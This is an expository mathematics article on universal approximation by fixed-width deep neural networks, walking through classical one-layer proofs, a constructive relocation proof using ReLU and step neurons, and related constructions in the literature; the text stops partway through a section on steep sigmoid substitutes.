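# Universal approximation by neural networks of fixed width: how the proofs work and what they show

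## What it means for a network to approximate every continuous function

A neural network here is a function that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. It has adjustable constants, called weights, and changing them changes the function. A universal approximation theorem guarantees that for every target function in some large class, usually the continuous functions (those without jumps), some choice of weights makes a network in a given family approximate the target as closely as desired. The best-known versions date from around 1989 and concern networks with one layer of neurons, which may be as wide as the target requires. In later work, most of it since 2017, the layers stay narrow and the network may have as many of them as necessary.

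Both kinds of theorem concern whether suitable weights exist. Whether a training procedure would find them is a separate matter.

### The parts of a network

A feedforward network alternates affine maps with activations. An affine map forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. The activation, a fixed function of one variable, then acts on each of those numbers separately. A common choice is ReLU, which is max(x, 0): it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In full, the network is

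F = A_L ∘ σ ∘ A_{L−1} ∘ ⋯ ∘ σ ∘ A_1,

where σ is the activation, the A's are affine maps, and the order of application runs from right to left. Each number that comes out of σ is the output of one neuron, and the neurons at one stage make up a hidden layer. No activation follows the last affine map. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, calls an activation there unnecessarily restrictive, especially a bounded one. An activation with values between 0 and 1, for instance, would trap the output between 0 and 1 too.

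Here is a network small enough to work out by hand, with one input and one output:

- First hidden layer: u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 1/2)
- Second hidden layer: t = ReLU(2u − 4v)
- Output: F(x) = t

For x = 0.3, u = 0.3 and v = 0, since 0.3 − 0.5 is negative, and the output is 0.6. For x = 0.8, the first layer gives 0.8 and 0.3, and the output is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. For x = 1.5, it gives 1.5 and 1, the weighted sum is −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. The graph climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, drops back to 0 at x = 1 and is 0 everywhere else. This is the tent function, which Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) use in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* to explain what extra layers add.

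The width of a network is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, so the tent network has width 2. Depth is the number of layers, including the output layer, so the tent network has depth 3. Conventions differ, and anyone comparing theorems has to check them. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers, which would give this network depth 2. Chu and Weinkove (2026), in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, include the input and output layers when they measure width, so their networks always have width at least the larger of n and m.

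### What counts as close

The theorems compare a network with its target on a compact set of inputs, which in n-dimensional space means a set that is closed and bounded. The interval [0, 1] and the cube [0, 1]^n are compact. The whole line is not, because it is unbounded, and neither is the interval 0 < x ≤ 1, because it is missing the endpoint 0. Approximation can fail on sets like these. The function 1/x is continuous for 0 < x ≤ 1 but grows without bound near 0, where every ReLU network stays bounded, so the gap between the two is infinite. On the whole line, a ReLU network with one input eventually becomes a straight line in each direction, so it cannot approximate sin x to arbitrary accuracy.

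A network F approximates a target f *uniformly* to within ε on a compact set K if |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every point x of K. For example, the constant 1/2 approximates the tent function uniformly to within 1/2 on [0, 1], and every other constant has a larger maximum error. When F and f have several outputs, |F(x) − f(x)| is the length of the difference vector.

*L^p approximation* is more forgiving. For some fixed p ≥ 1 it asks only that the integral of |F(x) − f(x)|^p over K be small. Large errors are then acceptable if they occupy little space. Take the target f(x) = 0 on [0, 1] and compare it with the spike

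g(x) = max(1 − 1000·|x − 1/2|, 0),

which is zero except within 0.001 of the midpoint, where it rises to height 1. The area under the spike is 0.001, so for p = 1 the two functions are very close. Uniformly they are a full unit apart. A narrower spike pushes the L^p error towards zero for every p, and the uniform error stays at 1.

Uniform approximation on compact sets implies L^p approximation, because if the error is at most ε everywhere on K, the integral of its p-th power is at most ε^p times the volume of K. The spike shows that the converse is false. The difference matters in practice for networks that classify points by region, which Cybenko (1989) studied in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. The correct output jumps at the border between regions and a continuous network's output cannot, so the network is wrong at some points. Cybenko showed that the total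 volume of these points can be made as small as desired, but the theorem for general regions does not guarantee where they lie.

The choice of error measure changes how wide a network must be. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found the exact width that ReLU networks need for L^p approximation and proved that the result does not hold for uniform approximation. Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024), in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*, list the known results for the two measures in separate tables.

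The *modulus of continuity* of f is the function ω(r) that gives the most f can change between two points at distance r or less. For the tent function, ω(r) = 2r until r reaches 1/2, and for the square root on [0, 1], ω(r) = √r. To cut [0, 1] into pieces on which the target varies by no more than 0.01, one can use pieces of length 0.005 for the tent, but the square root needs a piece as short as 0.0001 next to zero. For every continuous function on a compact set, ω(r) shrinks to zero with r, so some piece length works for any tolerance. This can fail on the whole line, where x² changes by arbitrarily large amounts over any fixed distance if one goes far enough out.

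A family of functions is *dense* in the continuous functions on K if, for every continuous f and every ε > 0, some member of the family is within ε of f at every point of K. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on [0, 1], but polynomials of degree at most five are not. Pinkus notes a similar limit for networks: if the number of neurons is capped, the error over any reasonable class of targets generally cannot be reduced below a certain level. Density is a property of the whole family, with no cap on size, and does not imply that its members approximate f efficiently.

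### One hidden layer of unlimited width

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons and one output computes a sum of the form

F(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + ⋯ + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where each w_j is a list of n weights and w_j·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Cybenko proved that these sums are dense in the continuous functions on the cube [0, 1]^n whenever σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. The theorem puts no limit on N or on the size of the weights.

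Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that one hidden layer of unlimited width with a continuous activation can approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Their theorem also covers many activations with jumps, including the step function, which is 1 for inputs of zero or more and 0 otherwise.

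A simple example shows why polynomial activation functions fail. If σ(t) = t², every neuron computes a quadratic in the inputs, and a sum of quadratics is also a quadratic. Every quadratic differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere on [−1, 1], so adding neurons doesn't help.

The other half takes more work, though each step is elementary. Suppose first that there is one input and that σ is smooth. The expression

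[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks it approaches x·σ′(wx + b), and setting w = 0 leaves x times the constant σ′(b). Repeating the trick k times produces x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. That derivative is non-zero for some b, because a function whose k-th derivative vanishes everywhere is a polynomial. So the networks come arbitrarily close to every power of x, hence to every polynomial, and Weierstrass's theorem does the rest. If σ has corners, as ReLU does, Leshno and colleagues first smooth it by averaging shifted copies. For several inputs they use the fact that sums of functions that each vary in only one direction are already dense, which reduces the problem to one input at a time.

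Approximation can fail without the added constants b. Leshno and colleagues give the example σ = sin, which is continuous and not a polynomial. Without the constants, every neuron computes sin(wx), which is zero at x = 0, so no sum of such terms can get close to cos x there, where cos x = 1.

Cybenko's own proof instead works by contradiction, without constructing any networks. If the networks were not dense, standard theorems of functional analysis (the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems) would supply a non-zero signed measure, a way of spreading positive and negative mass over the cube, against which every neuron integrates to zero. Scaling up the weights of a sigmoidal neuron turns it into something close to a step across a hyperplane, so the measure would have to assign zero to every half-space. Cybenko shows that only the zero measure does this, so the networks must be dense.

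Mukherjee and Talukdar prove that a network with one input and step-function neurons can approximate, to within any ε > 0, any function f on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds C. The construction divides the interval into N equal parts, where N is C/ε rounded up. At the start of each part, one neuron raises or lowers the output to the value of f there, so the output is a staircase that follows f. For f(x) = x² and ε = 0.1, this takes 20 neurons, and all their weights can be written down explicitly.

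### The reverse question

The classical theorem bounds the number of layers and lets the width grow. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) calls the opposite case, in which the width is bounded and the depth can grow, the theorem's natural "dual".

Feeding the output of the tent network into a second copy gives a graph with two peaks. Ten copies in a row give 512 peaks, still with width 2. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds at most one fold to the graph, as *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems* (Augustine, 2024) illustrates with small examples. The same zigzag would therefore take more than a thousand neurons in that layer. Depth also weakens the case against polynomials, because squaring a square gives a fourth power. These examples give some reason for optimism, but the zigzag is a single, very regular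 function, and universal approximation requires approximating every continuous function.

The exact form of a fixed-width claim is this:

*There is a number w, depending only on n, m and the activation, such that for every compact set K, every continuous f from K to m-dimensional space and every ε > 0, there exist a depth and a choice of weights for which a network of width at most w approximates f uniformly to within ε on K.*

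In a fixed-width theorem, the width is chosen first and must work for every region, target function f and tolerance ε. The depth and weights are chosen afterwards and can depend on all three. This order matters. If the width could also depend on f and ε, the classical theorem would already give the result with one hidden layer. If the depth also had to be fixed in advance, the result would be false for ReLU networks, because a network of fixed width and depth has a limited number of linear pieces, and some continuous functions oscillate too many times for that many pieces to approximate them closely.

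Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, note that fixing all the layer widths leaves a family with finitely many parameters. Having finitely many parameters does not by itself rule out density. Leshno and colleagues remark that one can design a continuous activation so intricate that a single neuron, suitably scaled and shifted, comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function of one variable on any interval. For ReLU and similar activations, however, the extra layers are necessary.

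Some fixed-width theorems use a measure other than uniform error on a compact set. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proves an early theorem for ReLU that keeps the same order of choices but measures the error by its integral over all of n-dimensional space. The smallest w for which the claim holds is called the minimum width. According to Chu and Weinkove, it is still unknown for standard activations for most combinations of n and m.

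The definition of a network also has to exclude skip connections, which let a layer receive the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. Hanin and Sellke point out that skip connections make the problem trivial. A network with one hidden layer of k neurons can be rearranged into k layers of one neuron each, and if every layer connects directly to the input and the output, the new network computes the same function. Without skip connections, a layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so later layers cannot recover any information about the input that a narrow layer discards.

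A proof by contradiction in Cybenko's style could show that some depth suffices for each target function and tolerance ε without showing how large that depth is or what the layers do. A constructive proof specifies each layer, so a reader can count how many layers the network uses as ε shrinks and check which neurons preserve the input and which compute the output.

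## The construction: cover the input region, then move one piece at a time

A constructive proof of a fixed-width theorem can be quite elementary if the network may mix two activations, with some neurons applying ReLU and others the step function. The theorem is this:

*For every continuous f from the cube [0, 1]^n to m-dimensional space and every ε > 0, there is a network of ReLU and step neurons, of width at most max(n, m) + 2, that approximates f uniformly to within ε.*

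The proof cuts the cube into small pieces on which f hardly changes and assigns each piece its own point outside the cube. The network then handles the pieces one at a time, with a group of layers for each. If the input lies in the piece, these layers replace it with the piece's assigned point. Otherwise they pass it on unchanged. After the last piece, every input has become one of finitely many points, and a simple function of one variable converts that point into an output.

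### Covering the cube

Since the cube is compact, the continuous function f is uniformly continuous, which means its modulus of continuity ω(r) shrinks to zero with r. For any ε > 0, we can therefore choose a single radius r such that, for every x in the cube, f stays within ε of f(x) at all points of the cube within distance r of x.

The cube is compact, so by the Heine–Borel theorem it can be covered by finitely many open balls of radius r centred at points of the cube. Let N be the number of these balls and c_1, …, c_N their centres.

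The shape of a ball depends on how we measure distance. In the maximum norm, the distance between x and y is the largest of the differences |x_j − y_j|, so a ball of radius r is a cube with side 2r. Cubes are convenient for a network because it can check whether a point lies in one by comparing each coordinate with a lower and an upper limit, whereas checking a round ball requires adding up squares.

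For the unit cube, we can write down the cover explicitly instead of using the Heine–Borel theorem. Slicing each side into K equal parts gives N = K^n small cubes with r = 1/(2K). Each point of a small cube differs from the centre by at most r in each coordinate, so its Euclidean distance from the centre is at most r√n. Any K with ω(√n/(2K)) ≤ ε is therefore enough. The number of cubes, K^n, grows very quickly with n and determines how many layers the network has.

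The rest of the proof still works if the pieces overlap or differ in size, so we can use fewer, larger pieces wherever f is flat. Sutherland (2025) makes the same point about one-dimensional staircases in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, where a new step is needed only once the target has changed by more than ε.

The proof needs only small changes for other compact sets. The network's first affine map can shift and shrink the set to fit inside the unit cube, without making the network larger. We then keep only the pieces that contain a point of the set, and for each piece we use the value of f at such a point instead of at the centre. Two points in a piece can be twice as far apart as a point and the centre, so r must be half as large.

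### Testing whether the input lies in a piece

Take the piece with centre c, and write c_j for the j-th coordinate of c. An input x lies in the piece exactly when, for every j, both of these numbers are zero or more:

x_j − (c_j − r) and (c_j + r) − x_j.

A step neuron can check each of the 2n conditions. Checking them all in one layer would take 2n neurons in addition to the n that hold x. Checking them one after another takes only two extra neurons but requires more layers.

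While the tests run, n ReLU neurons copy the coordinates of x from each layer to the next. ReLU leaves them alone because no coordinate is ever negative. One step neuron performs the current test, and one ReLU neuron, the accumulator, holds the sum of the earlier results. After the last test a step neuron compares the total with 2n − 1/2 and outputs the bit

b = step(total − 2n + 1/2),

which is 1 if all 2n tests succeeded and 0 otherwise.

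Each coordinate within its limits adds 2 to the total, and each coordinate outside them adds 1, since a number cannot be both too small and too large. So the total is n plus the number of coordinates within their limits. In the plane, it is 4 on the piece, 3 on the strips that extend from its sides, and 2 everywhere else. Any weighted sum of these tests that picks out the piece also responds on the strips, and the final comparison with the threshold removes that response.

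The step function is 1 at zero, so a point on a face of the piece passes. Neighbouring pieces share faces, so some points pass for two or more pieces. The order of the pieces will determine which one counts.

### Moving the piece

Let p be the location for the piece. The network replaces each coordinate x_j with

ReLU(x_j − b) + b·p_j.

If b = 0, this is ReLU(x_j), which equals x_j. If b = 1, the input lies in the piece and in the unit cube, so x_j − 1 is zero or negative. ReLU maps it to 0, and the other term adds p_j. Every point in the piece therefore moves to p, and all other points stay where they were.

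The ReLU formula can erase a coordinate without multiplying b by x_j because b is always 0 or 1 and no coordinate that needs erasing is larger than 1. The more obvious formula, (1 − b)·x_j + b·p_j, gives the same result but requires that product. Both b and x_j depend on the input, and an affine map can only multiply its inputs by constants.

The locations must be outside the cube. If p were inside it, a later piece might contain p, and the network would then move the point again, so its position would no longer identify the piece it came from. A simple choice is to send the k-th piece to (k + 1, 0, …, 0), which gives the locations first coordinates 2, 3, 4 and so on. If r < 1, every piece has an upper limit below 2 for the first coordinate, so a point that has moved exceeds that limit for every later piece.

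This gives an invariant, a statement that remains true after each stage of the process:

*After the network has dealt with the first k pieces, an input x that lies in at least one of them is at the location of the first piece that contains it. Any other input is still at x.*

For k = 0 the network has moved nothing, so the statement is true. Suppose it is true after the network has moved k − 1 pieces, and consider what the k-th stage does.

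If x lies in an earlier piece, its current position has first coordinate at least 2, so it fails a test, b is 0, and it does not move. If x lies in no earlier piece, its current position is still x, so the tests correctly determine whether x lies in the k-th piece. If it does, it moves to the new location, and otherwise it remains at x. In each case the statement also holds after k pieces.

The pieces cover the cube, so after all N stages every input has moved from its starting point to the location of a piece that contains it. An input on a shared face goes to the location of the lower-numbered piece.

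### Reading out the answer

Only the first coordinate, which we call z, matters at this point. It is one of the whole numbers 2, 3, …, N + 1, and z = k + 1 means that x came from the k-th piece. The output should then be f(c_k), the value of f at that piece's centre.

A piecewise linear function g can pass through any finite list of values, so choose g with g(k + 1) = f(c_k) for every k. In terms of ReLU,

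g(z) = f(c_1) + v_1·ReLU(z − 2) + v_2·ReLU(z − 3) + ⋯ + v_{N−1}·ReLU(z − N),

where each v_k is the change in slope at z = k + 1. The first, v_1, is f(c_2) − f(c_1), and for larger k it is f(c_{k+1}) − 2f(c_k) + f(c_{k−1}). If f has m outputs, each v_k is a list of m numbers.

The network computes this sum one term at a time. One neuron carries z, one computes the current ReLU term, and m accumulators add up the outputs. A partial sum can be negative, and ReLU would set it to zero, so the accumulators start from a large constant that the output layer subtracts. The readout has width m + 2.

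If x came from the k-th piece, the network outputs exactly f(c_k), and x is close enough to c_k that |f(x) − f(c_k)| ≤ ε. This bound holds for every x in the cube, so the approximation is uniform, which proves the theorem.

### An example with four intervals

To approximate f(x) = 4x(1 − x) on [0, 1], we can cut the interval into four quarters. The centres are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, where f equals 0.4375, 0.9375, 0.9375 and 0.4375. The quarters go to locations 2, 3, 4 and 5.

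For the input x = 0.3, the four stages run as follows:

| Piece | Position before | Lower test | Upper test | b | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| [0.75, 1] | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the second row the new position is ReLU(0.3 − 1) + 3 = 0 + 3. The readout function is

g(z) = 0.4375 + 0.5·ReLU(z − 2) − 0.5·ReLU(z − 3) − 0.5·ReLU(z − 4),

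and g(3) = 0.9375. The true value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the error is a little under 0.1.

The error is larger at other inputs, and largest at x = 0, where the network gives 0.4375 and the true value is 0. The point x = 0.25 belongs to two pieces, and the network treats it as part of the first, so the output there is 0.4375. Just to the right of 0.25, the output jumps to 0.9375, although the target is continuous and equals 0.75 at that point. Such jumps are harmless in the theorem because finer pieces make them arbitrarily small, but a network with continuous activations cannot produce them. A continuous substitute for the step function would leave some points near 0.25 only partly moved, so the proof would need a further argument.

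The two middle quarters have the same output value, so they could share a location. The invariant only specifies where each point goes, and the readout works as long as pieces at the same location have the same output.

### Counting neurons and layers

For each piece the network uses these layers:

- Layers 1 to 2n: n neurons hold the current position, one runs the tests in turn, and one holds the total so far.
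- Layer 2n + 1: n neurons hold the position, and one computes b from the total and the last test.
- Layer 2n + 2: n neurons compute ReLU(x_j − b), and one keeps b.

Adding b·p_j is part of a weighted sum, so the affine map at the start of the next layer can do it without an extra layer. Each piece therefore takes 2n + 2 layers, each of width at most n + 2.

The readout takes N − 1 hidden layers of width m + 2, followed by the output layer. The total depth is N(2n + 2) + (N − 1) + 1 = (2n + 3)N. The width is the larger of n + 2 and m + 2, which does not depend on f or ε.

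The four-interval network has width 3 and depth 20. For the same target, whose slope never exceeds 4, 20 intervals and 100 layers are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. A single hidden layer of about 20 step neurons could produce the same staircase, so with one input the fixed-width network is narrower but far larger overall.

The weights are moderate. The largest in the moving stages is N + 1, the first coordinate of the last location. Sutherland notes that a similar construction with ReLU alone needs very large weights, because a continuous function must be steep to approximate a jump. This construction avoids them because its activation already has a jump.

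It is possible to save one more neuron. Instead of adding up the test results, the network can keep a running bit that stays at 1 only while every test has succeeded. If the i-th test asks whether some weighted sum s_i is zero or more, the bit after that test is

b_i = step(s_i − M·(1 − b_{i−1})), with b_0 = 1.

As long as the previous bit is 1, this is the i-th test. Once a bit is 0, the large constant M makes the argument negative, so all later bits are 0 too. M = N + 2 is large enough, since no coordinate ever exceeds N + 1. We no longer need the accumulator or the layer that compared the total with 2n − 1/2. The moves now have width n + 1 and take 2n + 1 layers per piece.

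Park and colleagues proved that networks mixing ReLU and step neurons can approximate every continuous function uniformly on a compact set if and only if their width is at least max(n + 1, m). The construction with the running bit has width max(n + 1, m + 2). When there are fewer outputs than inputs, this equals n + 1, the smallest possible width. Otherwise, the readout makes the network one or two neurons wider than necessary, and Park and colleagues avoid the extra neurons by encoding the input as a single number.

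### Position as memory

The difficulty in a narrow network is storing information. In the standard wide construction, which Sutherland sketches, small networks placed side by side each test whether the input is in one particular box. The second hidden layer is then a list of zeros with a single 1 showing which box contains the input, and a linear readout assigns a value to each box. With the four intervals above, the list for x = 0.3 would be (0, 1, 0, 0). The list has one entry per box, so the width grows as the boxes shrink.

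Running the tests in sequence doesn't solve this on its own. If an early test shows that the input lies in the second piece, the network has to carry that result to the end, through hundreds of layers that deal with other pieces. Storing a separate bit for each piece would again take N neurons.

Relocation stores the piece number in the neurons that held the input. For x = 0.3, the number 3 replaces 0.3 and identifies the piece the point came from. The network loses the exact value of x but no longer needs it, because f is nearly constant on the piece. An input keeps all its coordinates at full precision until the network moves its piece. The network never needs an input's coordinates and its piece number at the same time, so the same n neurons can hold either. The bit b is free for reuse as soon as the move is complete.

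Alternatively, the network can keep x to the end and build up the output in m further neurons. Several published proofs do this, but the width then includes n + m.

### Covering arguments in wide networks

The covering idea also gives an elementary proof of the classical kind of theorem, in which the depth is bounded and the width is not. In *An elementary proof of a universal approximation theorem*, Monico (2024) uses only undergraduate analysis to show that three hidden layers suffice if the activation increases continuously from 0 to 1. The covers in this proof help to build functions that are close to 0 on one set and close to 1 on another, whereas those above divide the region into pieces where f is nearly constant.

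Monico starts with a point x_0 and a closed set B that does not contain it. For each point of B there is an affine function that is near 0 at x_0 and near 1 on a small neighbourhood of that point. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods, say N, cover B. The network has one neuron for each neighbourhood, with weights large enough that the neuron contributes less than ε/N at x_0 and more than 1 − ε on its neighbourhood. The sum is then below ε at x_0 and above 1 − ε on all of B.

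The same argument also works with a closed set A in place of the point. Each point of A has a function that separates it from B, finitely many of these functions are enough, and another layer of steep neurons combines them. Two hidden layers therefore separate A from B, and a neuron in the third maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. This construction doesn't move any points. It places all the functions in each finite family side by side in one layer, so the size of the cover determines the width.

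The final step assumes, for contradiction, that the best achievable error for some target is α > 0. Some network then has error below 4α/3. A function H separates the region where this network's output is too high by at least α/3 from the region where it is too low by at least α/3, with H above 5/6 on the first region and below 1/6 on the second. Subtracting α·(H − 1/2) from the output lowers it where it was too high and raises it where it was too low. A short calculation shows that the new error is below α everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that α was the best achievable error.

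The proof doesn't need to argue by contradiction, because the calculation works for any starting network and each correction cuts the error bound by a quarter. Starting from the zero function, 17 corrections bring the error below 1% of its initial size, and they can all be placed side by side in the third hidden layer. The proof doesn't show how many neurons each correction needs, since compactness guarantees a finite cover but doesn't limit its size.

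Sung (2026), in *Geometric separation and constructive universal approximation with two hidden layers*, makes this criticism of Monico's proof and gives a more explicit proof with one fewer layer. Sung covers a compact set with finitely many balls and builds, for each ball, a function with a dip at the centre. Summing one-dimensional dips along the coordinate axes gives a function that is also too low on slabs that extend far from the centre, much like the strips in the plane where three of four tests succeed. Sung evens this out by averaging over many rotated copies, then corrects the error repeatedly instead of arguing by contradiction. The resulting networks can be extremely wide, and Sung does not propose the construction as a practical algorithm.

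### Narrow ReLU networks that collapse boxes

Hernández and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, give a geometric proof much closer to relocation. They divide the region into boxes separated by thin gaps, collapse each box to a point, and then map each point to the right output value. Their networks use only ReLU and have width n + 1 for a single non-negative output.

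The collapsing step relies on the flat half of ReLU. In one dimension, the network can collapse the interval [0.3, 0.5] with two neurons,

u = ReLU(x − 0.5) and v = ReLU(0.3 − x),

both of which are zero on the interval. The next layer computes u − v + 0.3. To the left of 0.3 this gives back x, on the interval it is always 0.3, and to the right of 0.5 it is x − 0.2. In effect the network cuts the interval out of the line and slides the right-hand part over to close the hole.

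In n dimensions, enclosing a box in the interior of the grid takes two hyperplanes per coordinate, or 2n neurons. A box on an edge of the grid has no neighbours on some sides, so n + 1 hyperplanes are enough to separate it from the other boxes. Hernández and Zuazua therefore target only boxes along n perpendicular edges. A first layer of n + 1 neurons sends the target box to zero, and a second layer combines their n + 1 outputs into n coordinates.

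This also deals with the interior boxes. All the hyperplanes are perpendicular to coordinate axes, so each pair of layers acts on the coordinates separately, and squeezing one edge box flattens every other box in the same row. In a 10 × 10 grid, working along one edge reduces all 100 boxes to line segments, and working along a perpendicular edge reduces the segments to points. That takes about 20 pairs of layers instead of 100. Boxes other than the current target shift and lose dimensions along the way, so the proof includes a lemma showing that no two of them ever overlap. Relocation with a step neuron doesn't need such a lemma, because the other points don't move.

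A network of width 2 is enough for the finite set of N points that remains. It first projects them onto a line along a direction that keeps them distinct. Then it merges points that should have the same output. To merge two points, it places them where both neurons are inactive, which sends the two points to the origin. Finally, it sorts the merged points and moves each one to its output value. With M different output values, the network needs at most 2N + 4M − 1 layers.

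This construction proves approximation only in L^p. A continuous network has to pass from one value to another in the gap between two boxes with different output values, and Hernández and Zuazua do not control how it does so. They show that the output in the gaps stays bounded, and they make the gaps so thin that the integral of the error is small. This is not enough for uniform approximation, which requires a small error at every point, including in the gaps. The pieces in the elementary proof can touch because it uses step neurons, which are discontinuous.

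### Earlier proofs that move one point at a time

The idea of isolating a point and moving it elsewhere also appears in work on neural ordinary differential equations, networks in which the input moves continuously through space instead of jumping from layer to layer. Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua (2021), in *Neural ODE control for classification, approximation and transport*, use the fact that ReLU is zero on one side of a hyperplane to freeze one half of the space while moving the other half in any direction they choose.

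Three such motions relocate a single point in the plane, provided that no two points have the same horizontal coordinate. The first motion acts on the points to the right of the chosen one, pushing them down until they lie below it, and the second does the same on the left. The chosen point is now alone above some horizontal line, and the third motion slides the region above that line sideways until the point reaches its target. Sorting N points into regions takes 4N changes of the weights, including a preparatory step that makes the horizontal coordinates distinct.

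To approximate a target function, Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua cut the region into boxes on which the function is constant, discard thin strips between them, squeeze the boxes and steer each one to its value. This proves an approximation theorem in L². *Interpolation and approximation via Momentum ResNets and Neural ODEs* (2021) follows the same plan for a related type of network. It uses a fine mesh of boxes, compresses each box, and moves one point of each along a path to its destination.

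Continuous motion is more restricted than relocation. Two points following the same differential equation can never meet, so boxes with equal target values can be brought close together but not merged. On a line, points also cannot pass one another, which is why the theorem requires n ≥ 2. A network of step and ReLU neurons can merge whole pieces and place them in any order, even with a single input.

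The closest precedent for the move itself, in which a bit determines whether the network keeps a vector or overwrites it, is Sutskever and Hinton's 2008 construction for sigmoid belief networks. Each unit in these networks takes one of two values at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous layer. The construction was designed to produce a given probability distribution over lists of n binary values. According to *Universal Approximation Depth and Errors of Narrow Belief Networks with Discrete Units* (2013), it gave the first universal approximation result for deep and narrow networks of this kind.

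Smirnov (2026), in *Deep belief networks are exact*, restates the step with values −1 and 1. The network starts with nearly all the probability on one vector x_0 and transfers the right share of it to each of the other vectors in turn. For a single transfer, it copies the current vector Z forward while one extra unit detects whether that vector is x_0. If so, another unit B switches from −1 to 1 with the desired probability. The input to the j-th unit of the next vector is then

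w·Z_j + w·(B + 1)·t_j,

where t is the destination and w is a large weight. When B = −1 the second term vanishes and the unit copies Z_j. When B = 1 the second term is twice as large as the first and overrules it, so the unit takes the value t_j. In the elementary proof, subtracting b inside ReLU does the same job of clearing the old value.

Each transfer takes three layers, however large n is, and each layer has width at most n + 1. Detection takes fewer layers here because the vectors are the corners of a cube, and a single hyperplane can cut off one corner. A small box in the middle of a region needs tests on all its sides, which is why detecting it takes 2n layers. The network also doesn't need locations outside the cube. It tests only for x_0 and never moves a vector there, so no vector moves twice.

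A transfer can go wrong because the units are random, but Smirnov bounds the probability of this by (3n + 2)·e^(−w). With n = 10 and w = 20, the probability that any of the 1,023 transfers goes wrong is less than one in ten thousand. Smirnov's new result is that finite weights can give the target distribution exactly, provided every vector has positive probability. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't give a way to find them.

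## Which activations can play the part of the step

All the units of a belief network can be two-valued because its inputs are. A step neuron copies a bit b exactly, as step(b − 1/2), but it cannot copy a real number such as 0.3, so the construction for the cube used ReLU neurons to hold the input and step neurons to test it. Many other activations, including most of those in practical use, can both hold the input and test it. If they are continuous, however, some inputs near the edge of each piece are only partly moved.

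### Networks made only of steps

If every hidden neuron is an exact step, a first hidden layer of width w turns the input into w bits. Later layers receive only these bits, so two inputs with the same bits get the same final output. The whole network therefore takes at most 2^w values, no matter how deep it is.

With one input, the limit is lower. Each first-layer neuron switches at a single point, and these w points cut the line into at most w + 1 pieces. For example, if w = 3 and the target is f(x) = x on [0, 1], the output has at most four values. If the error is never more than e, every number in [0, 1] must lie within e of one of these values. Four intervals of length at most 2e must therefore cover [0, 1], so 8e ≥ 1 and the error is at least 1/8. A staircase with values 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 has an error of exactly 1/8, and extra layers cannot reduce it.

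*On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for more inputs. Along the straight line from the point where f is smallest to the point where it is largest, each first-layer neuron switches at most once. The network therefore has at most w + 1 constant pieces on that line, while f passes through every value between its minimum and maximum, so the error is at least (max f − min f)/(2(w + 1)).

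Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, showed that a step network with two hidden layers and unlimited width can compute every function that a deeper one can.

One remedy is to let some neurons in later layers read the original input through skip connections. Kong and colleagues showed that a single such neuron per layer can double the number of pieces with every layer. This still isn't enough at fixed width, because if the last hidden layer consists of w step neurons, the output again has at most 2^w values. Their networks for approximating x² avoid this limit by growing wider towards the end, but a fixed-width network needs at least one neuron in every layer up to the output that carries more than one bit.

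### Pairing the step with a copying neuron

One copying neuron is already enough to beat the limit. Let the first layer hold x and the bit s = step(x − 0.5), and let the second compute

step(x − 0.25 − 0.5·s).

For x below 0.5, s is 0 and the second step switches at 0.25. From 0.5 onwards, s is 1, which moves the switching point to 0.75. The result is 0 up to 0.25, 1 up to 0.5, 0 up to 0.75, and 1 after that. This function has four pieces, whereas a width-2 network made only of steps can produce at most three. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this trick repeatedly to produce as many switches as needed.

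The copying neuron can use ReLU, as in the construction for the cube, or the identity function. Another function with jumps can also replace the step. For example, Rochau and colleagues obtain uniform approximation by combining suitable continuous activations with the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number.

Gradient-based training cannot use the step directly. The step's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the gradient does not indicate how to change the weights. Kong and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s turned to sigmoidal activations, in effect smoothed steps, for this reason. Rochau and colleagues also prove uniform approximation for "stepped" versions of leaky ReLU, an activation that keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and identify sets of activations compatible with gradient training.

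### Steep continuous substitutes

The standard sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Multiplying its input by a slope factor k gives 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), which is within 0.01 of the step when |x| exceeds about 4.6/k. The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99, since the sigmoid reaches 0.99 when e^(−kx) = 1/99. With k = 1,000, the sigmoid differs from the step by more than 0.01 only for inputs within about 0.0046 of the jump, a region called the transition band.

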